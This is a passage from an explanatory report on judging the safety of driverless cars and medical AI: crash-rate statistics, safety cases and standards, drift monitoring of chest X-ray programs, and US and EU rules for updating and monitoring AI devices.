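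The company should decide before this last test what will trigger a withdrawal, such as waits that stay above one minute for five minutes. Otherwise a manager has to decide while the queue is growing and passengers are asking for rides. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, as well as tabletop exercises with city agencies, followed by road exercises if an agency asks for them. Fire crews and dispatchers should take part, because they know which streets they need clear and can check whether anyone answers the hotline.

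## Judging how much evidence is enough

Drills and track tests produce counts, such as 300 forced stops without an injury, and someone has to decide whether 300 is enough. Statistics can help with that decision by setting an upper limit on how unsafe the system could plausibly be, given that record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this to 5% and solve for *p*:

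(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 stops without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 stops in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate need not be close to 1%. The bound also does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

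In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

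That is the minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries requires 161 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. It still does not publish a separate death rate, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

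The target in aviation is much harder to meet. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so engineers would wait on average 1.14 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. At an average of 25 mph, all of Waymo's driving comes to about 11 million hours, roughly a thousandth of that 10 billion.

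Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The argument applies to software that runs many times a second. By the same calculation, a program that receives one input a day could reach the target after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For software that controls a car or an aircraft, testing can support only "relatively modest" claims, as Littlewood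 calls them in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

### When conditions or software change

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. Suppose the hospital shuttle completes 30,000 trips without an injury, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of injury per trip. If only 30 of those trips were in thick fog, the bound for fog is about 1 in 10. The hospital can't use the 1 in 10,000 figure to decide whether to run the shuttle on a foggy morning.

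A software update causes a similar problem, because strictly speaking a new release has no record. Waymo pools the crashes of all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few for statistical comparison. In its cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. The fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At that rate, one release could cover the distance in about four weeks, but it would be tested on its passengers and everyone else on the road.

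Starting from zero also wastes information, since most updates change only part of a system. *Conservative Bayesian* methods let an assessor count earlier evidence without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Here the assessor commits only to a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some low value ε, and the mathematics assumes the worst about everything else. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit *L* is at least

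θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 90% confident, based on design reviews and the previous release's record, that the shuttle injures someone on at most 1 trip in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 8,300 trips without an injury, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, the number is about 32,700, so the earlier evidence saves no trips. The lower figure holds only if the 90% is justified, and the previous release's record helps justify it only if someone can show that the update made nothing worse.

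Less severe events provide evidence faster because they happen more often. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, but only three with a serious injury or death. Testers can also count even more frequent events, such as hard braking or running a red light. However, it is difficult to estimate the rate of serious crashes from the rate of milder events. Human drivers in the same cities have roughly 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Applying that ratio to Waymo would have predicted about ten serious crashes, when there were three. The method overestimated the danger in this case, but it would underestimate it for a system that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally drives into a flood.

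Simulation can supply millions of miles of test driving, but these count as evidence only if the results match those on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out crashes that begin with a failure to detect a pedestrian. Before relying on a simulator, a company should use it to predict something measurable, such as the number of minor crashes in a new city next month, then record the prediction and compare it with what happens. Even if the simulator predicts minor crashes accurately, it may be wrong about fatal ones.

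Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but old crash reports contain no examples of mistakes that only software would make.

### Waymo's crash rates

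Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. These are its figures to June 2026 for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

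The benchmark uses police crash records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the first row, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The largest figure, 95%, is the least precise. It compares three crashes with about 58 that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Given chance variation in the crash count alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none.

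An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a smaller but substantial benefit. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with the US regulator from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 left. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. About 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

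Those cars had covered about 50 million miles. According to Electrek, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes and cover different years. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for its cars' concentration in busier districts, where people crash more often. That adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The gap is wider in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.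 But IIHS had only about 555,000 miles of data there, according to Collision Repair Mag. An average driver would have about two crashes over that distance, so its Austin result is weak evidence.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer" than an average human driver. The claim is true only for serious crashes, where Waymo is about 19 times safer. It is between five and six times safer for injury crashes and about three times safer for the crashes IIHS counted.

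Critics also object to using the average driver as a standard, because that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this objection. Across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

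Comparing Waymo with professional drivers would be a stricter test, but the company knows of no suitable public data. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, which Miller (2026) rejects. Waymo's published mileage includes none from New York. The human rate of serious crashes that Waymo uses as a benchmark is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a comparison between cities could easily reflect differences in the streets rather than in the driving.

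The drop in injury crashes does not seem to be explained by empty Waymos having fewer people to injure. Airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and those crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Outsiders can check most of this because the crash reports are public, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* notes that reviewers have occasionally found errors. Nobody can do the same for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

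Koopman thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and expects that it will take years to establish the net effect on safety at scale. That caution is right for deaths, freeways and other companies, but there is now strong evidence of a large reduction in injuries on the city streets where Waymo drives.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in one of every 10,000 miles. Waymo's 271 million miles would include about 27,000 such miles. If the cars had a serious crash every 9,000 miles in that condition, they would be more than 500 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is overall. Yet this would add only three serious crashes to the total, and the average would still look excellent.

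Waymo's handling of school buses shows that a crash rate can miss unsafe driving. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven past stopped buses, and it said the corrected software had reached every car by 17 November. NHTSA opened a query into that fix in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since that date, according to The Machine Record. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these events would not have raised its crash rate.

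Crash rates also omit other harms, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during San Francisco's power cut and Waymo's closed-lane incidents on freeways.

Dividing crashes by type helps, but a type's share of all crashes can rise even as those crashes become less frequent. Collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another make up about 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's, yet Waymo's rate of these crashes is 48% lower than the benchmark. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of intersection crashes is lower still, at 96% below the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which lets it include companies that publish no mileage, but it cannot show whether any type has become more or less frequent. Similarly, the IIHS finding that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark may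 only mean that Waymo drives more at night.

A company needs separate evidence for the conditions where failure would be most serious, and a way to combine it with average results. If a rare condition causes little harm in total, that is a good argument for letting a service operate while engineers fix a fault. The argument is weaker when the risk falls on a particular group, such as children getting off a bus, or when a storm makes the rare condition common for a day.

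### How a safety case works

A company has to decide whether to release a driverless system before there is a crash rate to judge it by. Waymo makes this decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The United Nations rule on driverless vehicles also requires one.

In a safety case, engineers start with a claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. They also give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. They often draw this as a tree, with evidence at the ends of the branches. Here is an invented fragment for the claim "the shuttle responds safely outside its operating conditions".

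| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects at least 199 of every 200 departures from its conditions | 600 staged departures, none missed | Testers staged only departures they could imagine | 4 misses in 200 real departures |
| It chooses a suitable fallback at least 99% of the time | 300 forced alarms across the route, no unsafe choice | The map may be wrong after roadworks | 4 unsafe choices in 100 real alarms |
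| It completes the fallback without hurting anyone at least 99% of the time | 300 track runs with dummies and cyclists, no contact | Dummies do not behave like frightened people | Any contact with a person |

The argument is that the shuttle can respond unsafely only if at least one of these steps fails. By the rule of three, the steps' failure rates are at most 0.5%, 1% and 1%. These add up to at most a 2.5% chance that any step fails, whether or not the failures are independent. If the shuttle leaves its operating conditions once in 1,000 trips, it responds unsafely on at most 1 trip in 40,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

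The threshold is four failures because, if the true failure rate were exactly at the claimed limit, four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The last row has a stricter rule because the company would not wait for four collisions with people.

A reviewer could still challenge the fragment. The figure of one departure per 1,000 trips probably comes from the shuttle's own alarms, which leave out the departures it missed. Weather records and roadworks permits would give an independent count. The staged departures may also be easier to detect than real ones, in which case the 600 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A sofa in the lane breaks none of the stated limits, so it needs a separate claim about unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer can find these gaps because the argument is written down, and would not find them in a folder of 1,200 successful test reports.

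### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers whole products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It also lists hazards, design practices and common mistakes that the case has to address, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The list helps teams avoid overlooking a topic. But the standard sets no maximum crash rate or other pass mark, so two makers could follow it and accept very different risks.

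AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers the machine-learned component inside a system. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, they would be:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirement into measurable ones, such as the distance at which it must detect a pedestrian in rain.
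3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate for those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and how the team trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the shuttle.

The second stage is the hardest to defend, because no set of measurable requirements covers every way a pedestrian might look. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled data before release, so a system that keeps learning in use needs further arguments. SACE, York's companion guidance for complete autonomous systems, includes a stage on operation outside the defined context, where the shuttle fragment would belong.

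### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Nancy Leveson, who helped develop the hazard analysis method STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She argues that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The strongest example of a long record replacing the search for faults comes from a conventional aircraft, the Royal Air Force Nimrod. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the serious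 fire hazard.

One remedy is to write the doubts into the case, as in the third column of the shuttle's table. Safety engineers call these doubts *defeaters*, and the team must answer each one with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This makes it harder to leave out bad news, but a team that believes in its product may list only doubts it can answer, so some should come from people outside the team.

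Independent review supplies such people, though the maker usually pays the reviewers and controls what they see. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, and the Nimrod Review criticised that adviser's work. Reviewers are more useful if they can run their own tests, choose conditions the developers have not seen and publish their disagreements. The developers of the shuttle could also give one group a week to find gaps in the argument and reward it for each one.

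The third remedy continues after release. UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. The last column of the shuttle's table is an example. For the claim "the car stops for a school bus that is loading children", one recorded instance of the car driving past such a bus would reopen the case. The company should decide in advance who receives that result and what they must do, because after release it will be weighing one bad event against passengers, revenue and a good average.

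## Monitoring and updating a system in use, as medical regulators require

A threshold in a safety case is useful only if someone keeps measuring the quantity it refers to. Hospitals have good reason to do this, because their scanners, patients and treatment rules change from year to year, while the program they bought usually stays the same. Long before AI arrived, regulators required makers of medical devices to track their products after sale, so medicine has some of the most detailed rules on *in-service monitoring*, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a system after its release.

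### Choosing signals and deciding who acts

The hypothetical clinic from earlier runs 10,000 chest X-rays a week through a program, which refers the 1,000 with the least certain results to three radiologists. The clinic can monitor four kinds of signal.

| Signal | What the clinic counts | When it knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner model, image brightness, patients' ages | Same day | A change in the right answer for the same image |
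| Outputs | Share of images flagged, cleared or referred | Same day | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Outcomes | Errors in a random sample that radiologists reread; later diagnoses | Days to months | Errors too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Overrides | How often staff reject a report, and why | Same day | Errors that staff accept |

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. If staff reject fewer of a program's reports than last year, the program may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking the reports. Outcomes can also mislead, because a program can change the outcome it predicts. When a correct warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the maker retrains the program on such records, it learns to stop warning about the patients whom warnings help most.

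The clinic needs a baseline for each signal, preferably from a silent trial on its own patients that lasts long enough to include a winter. It should set each alarm to sound before the signal reaches a level that would cause problems. For example, three radiologists can read 1,050 referred images a week, so the alarm on referrals has to sound before weekly referrals reach that number.

An alarm based on a single week's figures can miss a small, lasting change. Suppose radiologists reread 100 reports a week and normally find five errors. An alarm set at 12 errors would not sound during four weeks with 8, 9, 8 and 9 errors. A *cumulative-sum chart* instead keeps a running total. Each week's errors minus a tolerated number, here seven, are added to the total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. The same four weeks give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 6, so an alarm set at 5 sounds in the fourth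 week.

One named person should receive the alarms and have the authority to switch the program off, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person can work through four steps:

1. **Check the data feed.** A missing field or a changed image format can look like a new kind of patient, and technicians can often fix it within hours.
2. **Restrict.** If one scanner or ward accounts for the problem, send its images to radiologists and leave the program running elsewhere.
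3. **Retrain.** This suits a lasting change for which the maker can collect enough correctly labelled cases.
4. **Withdraw.** If nobody can say which reports are wrong, the clinic should stop using the program until somebody can.

The clinic should write down in advance what triggers each step. It also has to plan staffing in case the system is withdrawn, because radiologists used to reading 1,000 images a week cannot suddenly read 10,000.

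### Measuring how far the data have moved

Lenders use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether this year's applicants resemble the ones a credit model was built on, and many monitoring tools have adopted it. An analyst sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share now, *a*ᵢ, with its share in the baseline, *b*ᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. Here is the clinic's calculation for the program's confidence scores, using invented figures.

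| Confidence | Baseline share | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low (referred to a radiologist) | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| Total | | | 0.0875 |

By the usual convention nothing much has happened. But referrals have doubled to 2,000 a week, almost twice what the three radiologists can read.

The population stability index (PSI) can be high even when the population hasn't changed. With ten groups and 100 cases in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. Analysts usually calculate PSI for one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in a combination of variables, such as more young men and fewer young women while the overall mix of ages and sexes stays the same.

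A *two-sample test* takes chance into account. It asks how often a difference this large would arise if both samples came from the same distribution. For images, engineers first convert each one into a list of numbers with a neural network. They then often use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

Here *k* measures how similar two images are. If the old and new samples come from the same distribution, an old image resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the MMD is close to zero. To judge whether the MMD is large, a computer pools the images, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as high as the one between the actual old and new samples.

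Whether a difference is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of cases. If the share of flagged images rises from 10% to 10.4% between two samples of 100,000, the difference is significant by a standard test, although hardly anyone would notice it in practice. A clinic would want to know about a rise from 10% to 15%, but between two samples of 200 that rise is not significant. A clinic that tests one signal every day at the 5% level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

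### Estimating accuracy before the answers arrive

Neither PSI nor a two-sample test measures whether the program has become less accurate. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the program's outputs alone, and the simplest averages its confidence. If the program is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the images it gives 80% confidence, an average confidence of 93% implies that about 93% of its answers are right. This method fails if the program is no longer well calibrated in the new conditions, as when a network gives confident answers about unfamiliar images. It also fails under concept shift, because the program stays just as confident after the hospital changes its rule on lung nodules.

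Another method assumes pure label shift, so that only the frequency of the disease changes. The earlier pneumonia program flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If π is the share of patients with pneumonia,

share flagged = 0.90 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (share flagged − 0.10) / 0.80

When the program flags 14% of images, the clinic estimates that 5% of patients have pneumonia. If the program flags 26%, the estimate rises to 20%, and the clinic might conclude that an outbreak has begun. A new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy could cause the same rise with pneumonia no more common than before, if the program then correctly cleared only about 77% of patients without pneumonia.

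A radiologist can separate the two explanations by reading the flagged images, which no analysis of that 26% can do. In an outbreak, about 21 of every 30 flagged images would show pneumonia, compared with only about five if the scanner were faulty. Label-free monitoring is most useful for deciding when to pay for such a review.

### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared these approaches on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked the AUROC of a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and used MMD to compare the images, the classifier's outputs, or both between periods.

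The AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived. The test that combined images and outputs detected both the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. Radiologists could see the change themselves, because cloudy patches in both lungs had become common and patients with other illnesses were staying away.

This result supports monitoring the data, but it does not show that a drop in accuracy went unnoticed. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and the classifier may still have recognised those 14 as well as before. The danger was that it had no label for the new disease and might have classed a COVID-19 image as normal, an error the AUROC could not measure. The labels used to score the classifier also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels too.

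The researchers then changed the mix of patients artificially, comparing samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this test might therefore notice an increase in younger patients long before a similar increase in older ones.

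Sample size mattered too. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients when it had 4,000 images, but never when it had 500. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

Accuracy on individual findings was more sensitive than the average across all 14, but it was also noisy. An average can also mislead if the audited sample doesn't match the current patients. In a simplified version of an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women a month, and the program makes errors on 8% of men and 20% of women. The audited error rate is 9.2%. If women become 90% of patients but the hospital still audits 90 men and 10 women, the audited rate stays at 9.2% while the true rate rises to 18.8%.

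AUROC can also stay stable while a program's risk estimates drift, because it measures only how well the program ranks patients. Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict kidney injury in hospital patients and tested them on the following nine years of data. The models continued to rank patients well, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that sent alerts at a fixed risk level would have sent more and more unnecessary alerts.

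Recent work has turned from detecting a change to deciding whether it matters. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) examines cases where chest X-ray monitors disagree, what has changed in each case, and what action that justifies. It also notes that current health care guidance ties monitoring to a declared clinical response. The paper cites a monitor for a program that detects bleeding in the brain. This monitor runs several separate models on each scan and treats disagreement with the program as a warning. A hospital can use this method on a commercial product without seeing its inner workings, and learns which scans to check as well as whether the average has moved. The method's weakness is that models with similar training data may all make the same mistake.

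### The US plan for changes approved in advance

Retraining can fix drift, but it changes a product that a regulator has already reviewed. In the United States, a device's maker must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance in a *predetermined change control plan*.

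The 2024 and current (August 2025) versions of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* divide such a plan into the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. FDA recommends that the maker include only a few specific changes that it can test. The maker has to say whether people or software will make each change, and whether the change will apply to every device or only to those in certain hospitals. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

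The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version. The maker must fix the pass marks beforehand. If a new version fails because of the change, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another.

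A maker can release an update without asking FDA again if it follows the plan, but will probably need a new submission if it departs from it. Selling the updated device without a required submission would generally break federal law, and FDA could seek to seize the device. FDA's recommendations are not binding, though, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law.

### A worked plan for reading feeding-tube X-rays

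FDA's examples include a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the images it flags up the radiologist's queue. Its maker wants it to detect more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. FDA gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. The original version has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

| Part of the plan | What the maker commits to |
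|---|---|
| First change | Raise sensitivity above 90%, with specificity of at least 88% |
| Second change | Accept images from three more machines that meet a stated resolution |
| Data | Eight hospitals, two of them for testing only; two radiologists judge each tube and a third settles disagreements |
| Reason to retrain | 5,000 new labelled X-rays, or an alarm from the monthly audit |
| Pass mark | On 400 misplaced tubes, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 90% |
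| Release | Two weeks of silent running, then two hospitals, then all; the version number appears on every result |
| Roll-back | Return to the previous version if flagged images rise by a third without an increase in misplaced tubes |

A new version that detects 376 of the 400 misplaced tubes has a sensitivity of 94%, with a confidence interval of about 91% to 96%, so it passes. If 3% of tubes are misplaced, the maker has to collect more than 13,000 X-rays to find those 400. If the program detects 47 of 50 misplaced tubes on X-rays from one of the new machines, the interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so the program might be no better on that machine than the original was. FDA's example requires statistically equivalent performance on the new machines, and showing this would take many more than 50 cases.

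The impact assessment should count the patients made worse off by the first change. If 30 of every 1,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube, the original version flags about 26 of them, along with 97 X-rays where the tube is correctly placed. A version with 94% sensitivity and 88% specificity flags 28 and 116. Doctors find two or three more misplaced tubes sooner, but another 19 patients are moved up the queue unnecessarily, and everybody behind them waits longer. That is probably worthwhile, since feeding a patient through a tube that ends in the lung can kill them, but a hospital with a long queue may disagree.

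The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version immediately before it. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed specificity to fall by two percentage points each time, five updates could lower it from 90% to 80% without any update exceeding the limit.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an inadequate retrained version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests ten such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same test images would instead gradually fit the product to its test, and FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The maker could limit attempts and replace part of the test set every year.

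If the maker rolls back to the original version, hospitals that have the new machines will be left without a program that supports those machines, and their radiologists will have to go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival. The maker should warn those hospitals of this in the plan, before they install the update.

A plan approved in advance speeds up only the changes it covers, so some useful changes would still need a new submission. In FDA's example, the maker retrains the program to find collapsed lungs, which it does just as well, but the plan did not mention them. In another example, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings had planned an update but had to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding which answers are correct, so it also needed a new submission. This is a serious limit for concept shift, because a plan written around the old definition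 of a correct answer does not cover an update to the new one.

### What FDA expects after release

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This works for faults that someone notices and attributes to the device. But when a program misses a tumour, the doctor may learn of it a year later and never connect it with the software. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices in the FDA's adverse-event database and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety.

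The FDA has no general rule requiring every maker of AI devices to measure accuracy in use. In its recommendations on change plans, it asks whether the maker will monitor real-world performance and, "if not, why is it not necessary", so a maker can argue that monitoring is unnecessary.

In January 2025, FDA published a wider, 67-page draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). FDA later put the final version on its B-list of guidance it will publish if it has the resources. The document was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No final version seems to have appeared by early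 December 2026.

On 30 September 2025, FDA also requested comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, according to Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*. The questions covered metrics, evaluation methods, data sources, interaction with users, and what should trigger a response, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The request imposes no duties. In August 2026, FDA again asked about monitoring after release in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as widely varied.

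### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more on paper. Every maker must have a written plan for collecting data on its device after sale and must act on what it learns. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Makers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report every year, and makers of medium-risk devices at least every two years.

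The duty most relevant to drift is *trend reporting*. A maker must tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if that rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The maker's plan sets out how to detect such a rise. But someone has to recognise a wrong result as an incident before it can be counted, so this duty depends on rereading a sample of cases, much as the invented clinic does.

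The AI Act will add to these duties from August 2028. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. In December 2025 the Commission proposed leaving AI devices mainly to medical-device law (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The July 2026 amendments made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had wanted a single route through device law and called the result "not the outcome" it sought (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

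Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty applies even if nobody complains, so it is closer to drift monitoring than incident reporting is. Device makers can build this work into the surveillance they already carry out. Hospitals will also have to monitor the system as the instructions describe, and tell the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

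The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission can now limit some AI Act duties for medical devices, but not those in Article 72.

The EU AI Act gives makers a reason to leave old models alone. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a device before the high-risk rules begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A maker that notices drift in 2029 might therefore have to meet the high-risk rules if it retrains its model, but not if it leaves the model unchanged. Device law would still require the maker to deal with a known safety problem, but a slow loss of accuracy may not be recognised as one.

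For devices that fall under the Act, Article 43 has a provision similar to the American plan. If a system keeps learning after release, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first one.

### What makers disclose

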